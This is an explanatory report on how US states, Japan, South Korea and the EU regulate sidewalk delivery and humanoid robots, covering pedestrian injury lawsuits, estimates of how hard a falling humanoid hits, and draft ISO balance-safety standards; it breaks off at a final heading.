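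The World Economic Forum's *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces* argues that the default of robots giving way to pedestrians is inadequate. Its examples include an automated wheelchair whose passenger cannot steer, a robotic guide dog, and a robot rushing emergency supplies to a cardiac patient. The wheelchair and the guide dog are convincing cases, but in both the priority belongs to the person, and a law can give it to her directly. Pennsylvania partly does this by counting a disabled person in a powered wheelchair as a pedestrian. But the clause uses the words "operated by", so a court might have to decide whether someone whose chair drives itself is operating it. Japan has a more obvious gap. Its legal category includes robots that carry people, so a wheelchair steered by a remote operator would apparently have to give way to pedestrians even with a passenger in it.

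Emergency deliveries are harder because the robot is alone and nobody can see what is inside. In September 2026, videos spread of a woman blocking an Uber Eats robot in Philadelphia, and some commenters accused her of holding up life-saving medicine. Dooling (2026), in *No, Uber robots are not delivering medicine*, pointed out that the robots don't carry medicine and that Uber uses human couriers for prescriptions. The World Economic Forum's article notes that a logistics company could program its robots to exaggerate their priority, and the authorities would struggle to check. It suggests color patterns or quiet chirps to identify priority robots, but pedestrians would have to trust that these were used only for genuine emergencies.

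The robots' low speed also weakens the cardiac example. Avride's robots travel at up to 5 miles per hour, on trips of up to about two miles, so the longest trip takes at least 24 minutes. That is far too slow for a cardiac arrest, even if every pedestrian steps aside. Priority for medical robots makes more sense on a hospital campus, where distances are short and staff know what each machine carries. The article proposes testing priority signals on hospital campuses, among other places. There is no good reason for a robot carrying groceries not to give way.

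### A humanoid carrying the shopping

In *Are you ready for robots to roam your streets?*, Chander (2026), a law professor at Georgetown University, described a video of a Unitree robot carrying a person's shopping bags and compared the position of robots today with that of early motor vehicles in Britain. An 1865 act limited those vehicles to 2 miles per hour in towns and required a person with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead.

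Suppose a private owner takes her humanoid robot shopping. It is 1.3 meters tall, weighs about 32 kilograms, and carries her groceries beside her at 4 kilometers per hour while she holds the controller. That speed is above the 1865 limit, but the robot is slow and light by modern standards.

In Pennsylvania, the robot is well within the limits on weight, height and speed, but it does not meet the law's definition because its maker did not build it to transport cargo or goods. Unitree's standard R1, which lacks working hands, is an especially poor candidate. Legs alone would not disqualify a robot, since the definition doesn't mention wheels. In October 2025 the state authorized RIVR, whose delivery robots have legs with wheels at the ends, to operate in Pittsburgh.

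The same humanoid could qualify if its maker sold it as a grocery carrier, but the owner would then need a state authorization, a driver's license and $100,000 of insurance, and would have to give the city 30 days' notice. An owner using it for her own shopping would still not meet the supervision rules, because they require the supervisor to be an employee of the authorization holder, and she would be the holder herself.

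The humanoid isn't a pedestrian either. Although it goes on foot, the definition covers human beings. It also doesn't fit the state's category for self-balancing devices, which have two wheels and carry a rider, according to PennDOT's *Personal Mobility Devices*.

That leaves "vehicle", which the code, as quoted by Bike Law, defines as a device by which a person or property "is or may be transported" on a highway. A robot carrying a bag of groceries fits this definition, and because of "may be", so does a robot that could carry one but is not doing so. Pennsylvania General Assembly's *§ 3703. Driving upon sidewalk* bars every vehicle from the sidewalk unless it is human-powered, with exceptions such as mobility devices for disabled people. On a literal reading, then, the owner is breaking the law, although a 550-pound delivery robot could legally pass her on the sidewalk at four times her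 speed.

A judge might hesitate to adopt this reading, because it would also ban a motorized suitcase. But the state is already strict about electric scooters. PennDOT's *PA Micromobility Information Sheet* (2026) classes them as motor vehicles and confines them to private property. If a court decided that the humanoid was not a vehicle, the code would have no category for it. Either way, neither the insurance rule for delivery robots nor the state's override of city bans would apply, so the override would not stop Philadelphia from banning humanoids.

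**Japan.** The robot is 10 centimeters too tall. Even the R1, at 1.23 meters, is over the limit, unless the police leave its head out of the measurement because the head mostly holds sensors. The speed limit of 6 kilometers per hour applies to the fastest the robot can go, even if it walks more slowly, according to a guide for delivery companies from NEDO, a government technology agency. The robot would also need the large, visible stop button on its body, and a button on the handheld controller would not be enough.

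If a maker solved all of that, the need to notify the police would depend on how close the operator stays. Shimane Prefectural Police's *遠隔操作型小型車の遠隔操作による通行の届出等に関する事務処理要領について* (2024) interprets remote operation as control from too far away to stop the machine immediately, generally more than one or two meters. An owner right beside the robot would not be operating it remotely, so she would not have to notify anyone. If a friend controlled it from five meters behind, someone would have to notify the police a week in advance.

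The humanoid on sale today doesn't meet the standards, so its status is unclear. The Japanese word for "vehicle" in the law normally means something with wheels. If the police decided that it covered a walking machine, the robot would probably count as a motor vehicle and not be allowed on the sidewalk. Otherwise it would be an object its owner has with her, and the ordinary duty not to endanger others would apply.

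South Korea's weight and speed limits are no obstacle for the robot, and the permitted uses go beyond delivery. The robot needs a certificate, which would make it count as a pedestrian and require its owner to have insurance. It is less certain whether a private person out shopping can use the scheme, since the government opened it for businesses. Without a certificate, the older rules apply, which treated such machines as vehicles and kept them off sidewalks. Of the three systems, this is the easiest to extend to humanoids because a maker could apply for one model without asking the legislature for a new definition, though the certifiers would have to decide how to test a machine that can fall over.

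Florida's law comes closer to the scene in the video. Its delivery robot statute, published by the Florida Senate, has a separate category called a "mobile carrier", which may use the sidewalk if its owner stays within 25 feet. It may not carry people or animals. A humanoid would still have to qualify as a machine meant for carrying property, but the law at least provides for a private person walking with a robot. The statute's $100,000 insurance requirement applies to people who own and operate personal delivery devices and does not mention the owners of mobile carriers.

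## Injury claims against delivery robot companies

Some states require robot companies to carry insurance because they expect some pedestrians to claim on it, but few have. The best-documented case is in Tempe, Arizona, where a parking attendant sued Starship Technologies, whose six-wheeled robots delivered food on the Arizona State University campus. No court had ruled on her claims when the press reported the suit in July 2026, so most of what follows about fault is allegation. Two fixed cameras recorded the collision, so it is better established.

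### What happened at the Tempe garage

Trudy Perez, then 73, was working at the entrance to a campus parking garage shortly after 8 a.m. on September 22, 2023. She told the police that she waited for a Starship robot to pass and walked behind it, and that it then reversed into her and knocked her down. The responding officer's report, *Starship Robot Vs Ped Incident* (Van Buhler, 2023), records lower back pain and a fresh cut about four inches long near her left elbow. She declined an ambulance and said she would go to the campus medical center. *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (KYMA, 2026) reports that, according to her lawyers, she also had a spinal fracture that left her with "lifelong impairment".

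A police analyst, Jeffrey Nix, reviewed the camera footage. The robot rolled forward about four feet, stopped, and backed up to where it had started. It waited while another pedestrian walked in front of it. It set off again as Perez was walking past, and when she was almost directly behind it, it reversed and knocked her onto her back. It moved several feet away, reversed toward her again as she lay on the ground, and stopped before touching her. As it left, a car entering the garage almost hit it.

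*Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered 'Promo Codes' to Apologize* (2024), a 404 Media article copied in the AI Incident Database, quotes a Starship spokesperson as saying the robot had touched a pedestrian "at extremely low speed after detecting an oncoming vehicle". Van Buhler saw a car trying to enter the garage when the robot first backed up, before the collision, but he wrote that no car was entering when the robot changed direction "the second time when it struck Perez". If he counted the early reversal as the first, the second one knocked her down, and his observation contradicts Starship's explanation. If he counted the collision as the first, he thought the robot had hit her twice, which Nix's account contradicts. A jury could watch the video and decide what happened.

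The police recorded no crime. A Starship employee asked them for Perez's details so he could offer her the company's insurance information and "promo codes".

### What a victim has to prove

Perez is suing for negligence and strict product liability. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026), her complaint names both Starship and an unidentified remote operator, who allegedly either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her. It also alleges that Starship broke traffic law by failing to yield and used the campus as a testing ground for its self-driving technology. Starship blames Perez's own negligence, her pre-existing injuries and a third party (Carey, *Can You Believe It?*, 2026). Arizona normally allows two years for injury claims, so her lawyers probably filed by September 2025, well before the press covered the case.

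To win in negligence, Perez has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty is the easiest part of a negligence claim to establish. Anyone who sends a machine out among pedestrians owes them reasonable care, and Arizona has written specific duties into its traffic code. Arizona State Legislature's *Operation requirements* requires a delivery robot to yield to pedestrians and someone to monitor or control it so that it does not unreasonably interfere with them. Under Arizona State Legislature's *Operator*, only a business may run one, and a human agent must be able to monitor or steer it. The business counts as the operator "solely for the purpose of assessing compliance with applicable traffic laws", so this clause alone does not make Starship liable for an injury. Starship can still be liable under ordinary employment law, because an employer is liable for its staff's carelessness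 at work.

Breach means that the defendant fell short of that duty. Many American judges treat the violation of a safety law as carelessness in itself, and a robot that backs into a pedestrian has failed to yield to her. Otherwise, Perez needs to identify what a careful company would have done differently. That is simple if the operator steered the robot backward. If the operator was only watching, there may have been no time to react, because a robot moving at one meter per second covers the last meter in about the time a person needs to notice a problem on a video feed and press a button. Her better argument may be that the robot had already reversed once within the previous few minutes, which should have prompted someone to stop it. Starship had 19 robots out that morning, so the number of people watching them also matters.

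The video shows that the robot caused the fall, but Perez also needs medical evidence that the fall caused the fracture. Starship challenges the link between the fall and the fracture by referring to pre-existing injuries. Under the usual American rule, a defendant must pay for the harm it does to a frail person even if a stronger person would have escaped it, but not for harm that already existed.

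Damages cover Perez's medical bills, lost wages, and pain and suffering. Arizona juries divide fault by percentage, and each defendant generally pays only its own share. If a jury put her losses at $200,000 and assigned 10 percent of the fault to her and 20 percent to a driver approaching the garage, Starship would owe $140,000. Arizona State Legislature's *Insurance* requires the company to carry at least $100,000 in liability insurance, and Carey's figure of $10,000 is an error.

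### Blaming the design instead

A product liability claim would spare Perez from proving that anyone was careless, but a plaintiff must still prove that the product was defective, that the defect made it unreasonably dangerous, and that the defect caused the injury. Arizona's highest court restated these requirements on July 7, 2026, in *Maywald v. Toyota* (Beene, 2026). A driver had fallen asleep and crossed into oncoming traffic, and the couple he hit argued that his car was defective because it lacked a system to warn drivers who drift out of their lane. The court unanimously ruled against them. A product is defective if it is unsafe in normal use, and the court held that normal use of a car includes a driver who is awake.

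This ruling gives Starship an argument if Perez's lawyers say that the robot should have had better rear sensors, because a claim over a missing safety feature failed against Toyota. They would do better to argue that the robot reversed into someone on a sidewalk while working as its maker intended. Unlike a sleeping driver, who is responsible for his car, Perez had no control over the robot.

If Perez proves a defect, the jury must decide whether it made the robot unreasonably dangerous. If ordinary consumers have enough experience with a product to know how safe it should be, the jury asks whether it fell short of that standard. Otherwise, the jury weighs the design's risks against its benefits, considering factors such as how likely and serious injuries are, whether the danger is obvious, whether care can avoid it, and whether the maker could remove it without spoiling the product or making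 it too expensive. Perez can argue that nobody expects a robot that has just driven past to come back, and that a bystander has no instructions to follow. Starship can point to the robot's low speed and usefulness.

A more basic difficulty is that Starship may never have sold the robot. The rule Arizona adopted, reproduced in *Ultimate User, Consumer, or Bystander*, applies to a business that "sells" a defective product of a kind it normally deals in. JSH's *Products Liability* (2025), a guide by an Arizona law firm, adds that the defect must have existed when the product left the defendant's control, and a robot in the company's own fleet has never left its control. Many states have extended the rule to companies that rent out products, but Starship's customers order food rather than rent robots. Being a bystander is less of a problem, since the couple in the Toyota case were in the other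 car and the court did not reject their claim for that reason.

Under Beene's opinion, a claim of careless design also requires proof of a defect. If the design claims fail, Perez still has her claim that Starship operated the robot carelessly, and she needs the company's records for that claim.

### The company holds the evidence

The garage footage does not show whether a person or the software made the robot reverse, which is presumably why Perez's complaint alleges both. The answer would be in the robot's video, its sensor readings, the commands it received and the software version it was running. Control room records would show who was watching the robot and how many others they had on screen.

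A victim can demand the company's records in discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Discovery normally starts after she sues, so she has to accuse someone before she can find out what happened. Her lawyer can write to the company early and tell it to preserve its data, and a judge may penalize the company if it then destroys evidence.

In Tempe, Starship told the police that footage would be available about 24 hours after its robots returned to their dock. Nothing in the police report shows that the police received it. KYMA and Carey both wrote that Starship gave the police the robot's video, but the officers relied on the fixed cameras.

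Companies have been more forthcoming when they were the victims. After two students took a Starship robot into their dormitory, the company told police that it had no video because the robot was idle, but it supplied movement data, including evidence of "vertical movement" that matched an elevator ride. The police arrested the students for felony theft. 404 Media reported that footage Serve gave the Los Angeles police helped convict a man who had tried to steal one of its robots. It also found that campus police at universities that work with Starship were told to contact the company immediately after any incident so that it could "lead" the investigation.

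Reporting even a minor collision with a delivery robot can take hours. In Philadelphia in April 2026, an Avride robot weighing about 150 pounds bumped Li Gordon-Washington from behind and, she said, kept coming at her once or twice more. She had only a scratch. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026), she said she made about ten phone calls over half a day to Uber, Avride and public offices. A dispatcher on the city's complaint line suggested filing a police report to get the video, which she thought would waste police time. Avride notified the state, as Pennsylvania requires, and the transportation department said it was the first such report it had received. No federal agency appears to collect such reports. The highway safety regulator said sidewalk robots are not motor vehicles and referred complaints to state and local authorities.

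Perez was lucky that the fall happened in front of two cameras. Starship is now leaving more than 60 campuses and moving its 1,200 robots to cities, according to *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation* (King, 2026). A pedestrian there may have to rely on a shop's camera or a passer-by's phone for evidence.

### A cyclist in New Jersey and a scooter user in California

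Conor Shannon was cycling home from work in Jersey City on October 22, 2025, when an Avride robot entered the bike lane in front of him. He went over the handlebars, suffered a concussion and a broken collarbone, and woke up as people were helping him into an ambulance. A witness, Sarah Ahern, told News 12 that the robot tried to continue its delivery (*New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot 'hit-and-run'*, 2026). She blocked it with her leg and photographed it. Her account is valuable because Shannon remembers little and Avride owns the robot's data.

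Despite that headline, Shannon had not yet sued when the Miami Herald's *Bicyclist to Sue After Crash With Robot That Allegedly Tried to Flee* (2026) appeared a few days later. In mid-July, *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) still described him as planning to. His lawyer, Adam Lederman, intends to sue Avride and Uber and expects discovery to show that the companies need to run their robots on real streets to make them safer. Lederman will probably also quote Avride's website, which promised that collisions with people were "out of the question". Avride declined to discuss the case but said its robots are programmed to obey traffic laws.

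OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists a cyclist's head injury and broken collarbone among the harms that Serve and Coco robots caused in the city. Shannon had the same injuries, and the entry, which gives no name or date, is most likely a garbled version of his crash. Injury counts based on databases like this one could include him twice.

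In West Hollywood in September 2025, a Serve robot cut in front of Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy and was riding a mobility scooter, and stopped abruptly, and the two vehicles touched. Chaney's video of the incident spread widely, and he said the jolt could have made him fall if he had been on crutches. According to Particle News, Serve said that the robot had not reversed, but had misread his intentions and made a fail-safe stop. Stopping is usually the safe choice for a wheeled robot, but here it put an obstacle in Chaney's path.

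Serve's admission that its system had made a mistake would help prove breach, but without an injury Chaney would have little to claim for in negligence. He instead asked for an accessibility council, which Serve promised to create, according to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025). So far, none of these encounters has produced a judgment on what a robot company owes an injured pedestrian.

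### When a private person owns the robot

In Tempe, Starship designed and owned the robot, wrote its software and employed the people who watched it. Perez therefore knows whom to sue whether the software or the operator was at fault, but it is difficult for her to prove what went wrong.

When a humanoid robot is privately owned, an injured person may have to sue several defendants instead of one. The cyclist with the broken wrist in the earlier example might have to sue the friend who was steering, the owner and the maker. Product liability law fits her claim better than Perez's, because the maker sold the robot. But under Arizona's percentage rule, having several defendants could cost her money. If a jury awarded $100,000 and divided the fault equally between the friend and the maker, the maker would owe $50,000. If the friend had no savings or insurance, the cyclist would not collect the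 rest.

Someone injured by a hobbyist's humanoid robot might not be able to identify the person to claim against. Arizona requires delivery robots to display the operator's name, contact details and an identification number, according to the Arizona State Senate, but a hobbyist's humanoid needs no such label. The state's insurance rule also covers only businesses that operate delivery robots, and it is uncertain whether the owner's household policy would pay.

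The evidence is weaker too. There is no control room or shift record, and if a friend was using a handheld controller, there may be no record of what he pressed unless the robot or its app saved it. Any data could be on the robot, where the owner can erase it or lose it in a repair, or on the maker's servers. Unitree's servers may be in China, where an American court's request for evidence would have to go through government channels and could take many months. European courts will soon be able to order makers to disclose evidence in product liability cases.

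Without logs, the cyclist would have to rely on witnesses and bystanders' videos. Witnesses might have noticed whether the friend was careless, and people tend to film humanoids in public. The videos could show where the robot stumbled, but not whether its balance software had failed or the friend had pushed the control stick the wrong way.

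## Falling and stopping: the draft safety standard for robots that balance

Whoever the injured cyclist sued, her lawyers would want to compare the robot's behavior with an agreed rule for what a humanoid should do when it trips. Engineers write such rules into safety standards, and many American courts let a jury hear whether a product met them. No published standard deals specifically with a humanoid on a sidewalk. The closest document is ISO 25785-1, a draft from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for industrial robots that must keep their balance. The draft doesn't cover public streets, but it has to address a problem that anyone walking an R1 through a city also faces, which is how to stop a machine that falls over when its power goes off.

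### Why an emergency stop can cause a fall

Most machines are safest with the power off. The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 sorts stops into three categories. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors at once. A category 1 stop halts the machine under control, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop halts the machine but leaves the motors powered. An emergency stop normally has to be category 0 or 1, so it ends with the motors off.

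Either kind of stop works for a robot on wheels. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck et al., 2026) describes German tests in which a panel of experts pressed the emergency stop on a litter-collecting robot and a sweeping robot. Both stopped immediately and passed.

A category 0 stop in mid-stride makes a humanoid fall, usually in the direction it was already leaning. A category 1 stop works only if the robot first reaches a posture it can hold without power, such as sitting. A category 2 stop leaves the robot standing and balancing, which helps if the danger is a swinging arm but not if the fault is in the balance software. Japan's rule for delivery robots, which requires a stop button on the machine that bystanders can reach, could endanger them if applied to a humanoid, because anyone close enough to press the button is close enough for the robot to fall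 on.

ISO's summary of the draft standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, uses the term "actively controlled stability" for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition covers four-legged robots and machines that balance on wheels as well as humanoids. Novanta, a parts supplier that belongs to the working group, describes the challenge in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* as designing safety systems for machines that can lose stability.

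### How hard a small humanoid lands

A simple model gives a rough idea of the danger. Treat a robot 1.3 meters tall and weighing 32 kilograms as a uniform rod that tips over about its feet. Its center of mass starts 0.65 meters up, so by the time it lies flat it has released

energy = m × g × L/2 = 32 × 9.8 × 0.65 ≈ 204 joules,

where m is the mass, g the acceleration of gravity and L the height. In the model, all of this becomes energy of rotation, which for a rod turning about one end is ½ × (mL²/3) × ω², with ω the speed of rotation. Setting the two equal gives ω² = 3g/L, and the head moves at

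v = ω × L = √(3gL) = √(3 × 9.8 × 1.3) ≈ 6.2 meters per second.

That is about 22 kilometers per hour, compared with 18 for an object dropped from the same height, because the rigid body transfers energy from its lower parts to its head. The mass cancels out, so a lighter robot of the same height lands just as fast, though with less energy.

| Robot | Height and mass | Energy released | Head speed at the ground | Time to fall from a 5° lean |
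|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree R1 | 1.23 m, 29 kg | 175 J | 6.0 m/s | 1.05 s |
| Worked example | 1.30 m, 32 kg | 204 J | 6.2 m/s | 1.1 s |
| Unitree G1 | 1.32 m, 35 kg | 226 J | 6.2 m/s | 1.1 s |
| 1X NEO | 1.68 m, 30 kg | 247 J | 7.0 m/s | 1.2 s |

A 100-kilogram delivery robot moving at 5 miles per hour has about 250 joules of kinetic energy, roughly as much as a falling NEO has. The Avride robot that bumped a pedestrian in Philadelphia weighs about 150 pounds and would have 170 joules at that speed. The heaviest and fastest robot that Pennsylvania allows on a sidewalk would have about 3,600 joules.

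The two robots have similar total energy, but the delivery robot's comes from its speed, so a speed limit reduces it and the brakes can remove it. The humanoid's comes mostly from its height, so it has that energy even when standing still, and walking at 1 meter per second adds only 16 joules. A delivery robot also tends to hit people in the legs, whereas a falling humanoid can hit a child in the head.

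The model is crude. Real robots carry heavy motors in their hips and legs, which lowers their center of mass and the energy of a fall. When the power fails, the knees may fold, so the trunk drops perhaps half a meter, reaching no more than about 3 meters per second, before it tips over. Friction in the joints also absorbs some energy. But a robot that falls with an arm stretched out reaches further than its own height, and an initial push adds speed. For a small humanoid that topples stiffly, 6 meters per second is a reasonable estimate, and many real falls would be slower.

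### What such a fall could do to a person

A falling robot can hit a standing bystander before it reaches the ground. Memmesheimer and colleagues' panel used a padded post one meter tall to represent a standing five-year-old. If the child stood about 80 centimeters from the example robot, their heads would collide once the robot had tipped through 40 degrees. The robot's head would be moving at 3 meters per second, and the fall would have released 47 joules. Starting from a 5-degree lean, the robot would hit the child in about 0.8 seconds, which leaves a small child little chance to get out of the way.

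Crash researchers rate blows to the head with the Head Injury Criterion, a score based on how sharply the head accelerates and for how long. American crash rules allow a score of up to 700 for a dummy representing a six-year-old. A rod pivoting at its foot hits like a free mass one third as heavy, here 10.7 kilograms. If the child's head weighs 3.5 kilograms, and the robot's shell and the child's skin together give way by one centimeter, the score is about 45. If they give way by only 3 millimeters, it is about 270. The blow alone would therefore probably not cause a severe brain injury. But the score does not account for a hard edge cracking the skull or for the child falling and hitting the pavement.

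The danger is much greater for a toddler sitting on the ground or a child who has already fallen. The robot hits them at nearly full speed, and because a head with pavement behind it can't move away, much of the load goes into crushing it.

For an older person, the robot's energy matters less than the energy of their own fall. Someone weighing 65 kilograms whose center of mass drops 0.8 meters releases about 510 joules, two and a half times as much as the example robot. Most broken hips in old age come from ordinary falls, so a robot can cause one just by knocking someone off balance. The spinal fracture alleged in the Tempe case would be an injury of this kind.

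A humanoid can also hurt someone without falling, as when one kicked a child at a public demonstration in June 2026.

### Four ways to avoid falling on someone

A robot can sit or kneel before its power goes off. Sitting might lower its center of mass to 25 centimeters above the ground, leaving only 78 of the original 204 joules to be released. This suits a planned stop, such as when the battery is low or an operator presses a button. The robot needs working joints, enough battery power to finish the movement, and sensors that can find a patch of ground clear of people and animals.

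It also needs about a second of reliable balancing, which makes the balance software a safety function, meaning one whose failure could increase the danger. Engineers grade safety functions by how often they may fail dangerously. Performance Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, or 114 years of continuous running. Much of today's walking software is a trained neural network, and it is very hard to prove that a neural network fails so rarely. A maker could instead add a second, simpler controller that only makes the robot sit, but that controller would need its own trustworthy sensors and would have to take over before the robot leaned too far.

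A robot can often avoid falling by stepping in the direction of the fall. In the simple model of a mass on a light stick, the foot has to land v × √(h/g) from the point directly below the center of mass, where v is the speed of the center of mass and √(h/g) is the 0.27 seconds worked out earlier for a robot the size of the G1. A shove that leaves the robot moving at 1 meter per second requires a step of 27 centimeters. A shove twice as strong requires 54 centimeters, which a small robot may not manage in time.

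The software must work out where to step within a fraction of a second, and it must also know whether anyone is standing there. If a child is there, the robot can step on the child, step somewhere less useful and perhaps fall, or fall in a chosen direction. Choosing well requires sensors that cover the area all around the robot, including close to its feet, and a rule that the maker has written in advance. That rule could become evidence in a lawsuit over the design.

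Machine-safety engineers usually assume that a person approaches at 1.6 meters per second. If the robot walks toward them at 1 meter per second and needs one second to detect them and sit down, the gap shrinks by 2.6 meters in that time. The robot covers another 1.3 meters if it falls anyway, so it needs 3.9 meters of clearance. A factory can mark out that much floor, but on most sidewalks the robot would be sitting down constantly.

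The assumed walking speed also suits streets poorly, because children run there. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft discussed below, cites the standard on approach speeds but warns users to consider whether the figures suit "elderly people and children".

**Limiting the force of contact.** Some industrial robots work beside people without a fence because their maker limits how hard they can press or hit. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification, gives limits for each part of the body. The limit for the forehead is 130 newtons, the weight of about 13 kilograms. The specification allows a higher force for a brief impact on an arm or a leg, but not on the forehead. The limits are set around the onset of pain, so a force above them will not necessarily cause an injury.

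Motors that sense resistance can keep a moving arm within such a limit, but not a falling robot, because gravity supplies the force. Absorbing the 47 joules in the standing child example without exceeding 130 newtons would take 36 centimeters of padding. NEO's soft body should reduce cuts and bruises, but no humanoid could carry enough foam to keep a fall onto someone's head within this limit.

A street humanoid would probably need to combine the first two methods, with padding for the falls they fail to prevent. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and identifies control methods that cope with hardware failures and falls as a recent trend. Most of the studies concerned physical safety, while fewer dealt with standards, and Sárosi found that research was slow to take up the key safety standards.

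A buyer would also need to know how often a robot falls. After a test without a fall, the highest fall rate still plausible at 95 percent confidence is about three divided by the distance walked. Showing that a robot falls less than once in 100 kilometers would therefore take 300 kilometers without a fall. An R1 walking at 4 kilometers per hour, with a battery that lasts about an hour, would need 75 charges to cover that distance. The result would apply only to the surfaces and software version tested.

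### What the draft covers, and when it might arrive

ISO 25785-1 has moved fairly quickly for an international standard. British manufacturers had until April 12, 2025 to comment on the proposal, according to their trade association, the MTA. *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, a page from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), lists it as a working draft in June 2025. By June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under review by experts from national standards bodies. Before publication, it would normally still need a vote on a draft open to public comment and then approval of the final text.

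The service robot standard discussed below entered its first vote in August 2024, and ISO had not published it 22 months later. If ISO 25785-1 went to a vote in early 2027 and took as long, it would appear in late 2028 at the earliest. *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, from the German standards body DIN, shows that Europe also plans to adopt ISO 25785-1. A second part of the standard will cover how companies build these robots into particular workplaces.

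The draft would not apply to the cyclist's accident, for two reasons. It covers only industrial environments, which it defines as workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so a public sidewalk is outside its scope. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under the control of a driver or operator, including by remote control, so it would exclude an R1 steered by a hobbyist with a handheld controller, even in a factory.

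The second exclusion makes less sense for humanoids than for other machines. An operator who steers a forklift is responsible for nearly everything it does, but a humanoid's operator does not control its balance. If the robot trips over a curb, it has the same balance problem whether a person or the software chose the route.

### Standards for robots among the public

The committee's summary refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 for consumer and household robots. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, and ISO is replacing it with one for service robots generally. National members voted on a draft from August to November 2024. iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* shows that ISO registered the final draft on July 24, 2025, and ISO still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026.

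The 2024 draft is much closer to what a humanoid needs. It covers personal and professional use, and its contents include power failure, as well as instability during travel, when carrying loads and after a collision. It also has sections on manual and autonomous modes and on making people aware of the robot.

However, the draft's scope leaves gaps for humanoids on streets. It has no requirements for robots taking part in road traffic, so a maker could follow all of it and still have no guidance on crossing a road. It excludes robots used by the military or public forces, and robot toys, which could matter for a small humanoid sold mainly as entertainment. It also excludes every robot made before its publication, so humanoids already on sale would remain outside the new edition. The final text may differ from the 2024 draft.

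On December 2, 2026, China's industry ministry announced that it would seek comments on plans for its own mandatory standards for humanoid robots, including one on mechanical safety, according to Xinhua.

### What European law will require from January 2027

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), on machinery, is law. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from January 20, 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organization that follows workplace safety in Europe, and an official note published by the Northern Ireland Assembly.

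The regulation defines machinery broadly, as linked parts with a drive system, at least one of which moves, joined for a specific application. A machine that lacks only its application software also counts, so a maker can't avoid the regulation by selling a humanoid without that software. A few exclusions could still matter: machines designed for police or military purposes, machines for temporary research use in laboratories, and household appliances that fall under the EU's electrical or radio equipment rules. The maker of a housework robot with a wireless connection might claim the last exclusion, but that would be harder to defend for a robot that its owner takes outside.

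Several of the regulation's safety requirements are awkward for a machine on two legs:

- The maker must build the machine stable enough to avoid overturning or falling during any action involving it. If its shape does not offer enough stability, the maker must provide a way to anchor it. No one can anchor a walking robot to a sidewalk.
- A power failure or a lost connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. For a humanoid under remote control, a lost radio link is manageable if the robot stops and stands still. A dead battery is not, unless the robot keeps enough charge in reserve to sit down.
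- After a normal stop, the machine must cut the power to its motors. Where it has to keep them running, it must monitor and maintain the stopped condition. A humanoid standing still would have to rely on this second rule.
- The emergency stop must end the danger as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". Where necessary, it must trigger protective movements or allow them.

The last of these comes closest to solving the problem. Read literally, it prohibits a button that drops a robot onto the person beside it but allows one that makes the robot sit down first. The regulation also waives the emergency stop if one would not reduce the risk, so a maker could argue that a humanoid is better without one. That argument would be weak for a robot that can sit, because a stop that ends in sitting reduces the risk.

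A strict reading of the stability rule could keep every humanoid off the European market, since any of them can fall. In practice, regulators are more likely to accept a robot if its maker can show that it rarely falls and that it protects people when it does. Once the EU officially recognizes a standard as harmonized, a maker that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. ISO drafted the new ISO 13482 for this purpose, with an annex matching it to the regulation. Until the EU recognizes a suitable standard, a maker has to show compliance through its own risk assessment, and a court may later judge whether that assessment was good enough.

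EU countries may not block the sale of machines that comply with the regulation, but they may set rules to protect people when others use these machines, so they could limit the use of walking humanoids in public. An owner's change that makes the robot less stable can count as a "substantial modification" under the regulation.

The rules for balance software that relies on AI face a further delay. EUROGIP explains that an EU law in force since July 27, 2026 moved the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines out of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission has until August 2, 2028 to add them to the machinery rules. The machinery regulation could therefore apply for about a year and a half without its specific AI requirements, although its general safety requirements will cover AI-driven machines from the start.

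### Testing robots where people walk

The German study shows that testers are far from having a procedure for public places. Between 2023 and 2025, its panel assessed a litter-collecting robot in a park, a sweeping robot in a railway station underpass in Ulm, and a Pepper robot recommending books in a library. Pepper has a human-like upper body but no walking legs, and it stayed attached to its charging station, so none of the tests involved a fall.

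When the panel chose its safety tests, it found "few, if any, applicable standards" for robots in public spaces. Memmesheimer and colleagues conclude that no safety standard in Germany covers everyday public encounters between people and robots. Industrial standards assume that the people near a robot are healthy working adults who know the risks, but children and older people may not recognize a hazard or be able to avoid it.

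The panel therefore made its own test objects for the park robot. Besides the post for a standing child, it made a half-meter-high cylinder for a squatting child, a pole for a hiker's stick, and a thin chrome pipe for the leg of a charcoal grill. The robot's camera detected most of them but missed the grill leg. The maker had not certified the camera as a safety device, so the robot depended for protection on its bumper, which works only on contact.

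The panel then drove the robot into force-measuring devices at 0.3 meters per second, its target speed in autonomous mode. Under remote control, the robot moved faster and exceeded the acceptable force limit. The example humanoid's head would hit a standing child at ten times the park robot's autonomous speed. A hobbyist walking an R1 would be using remote control, the mode in which the park robot exceeded the limit.

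## The child kicked at a public demonstration in June 2026

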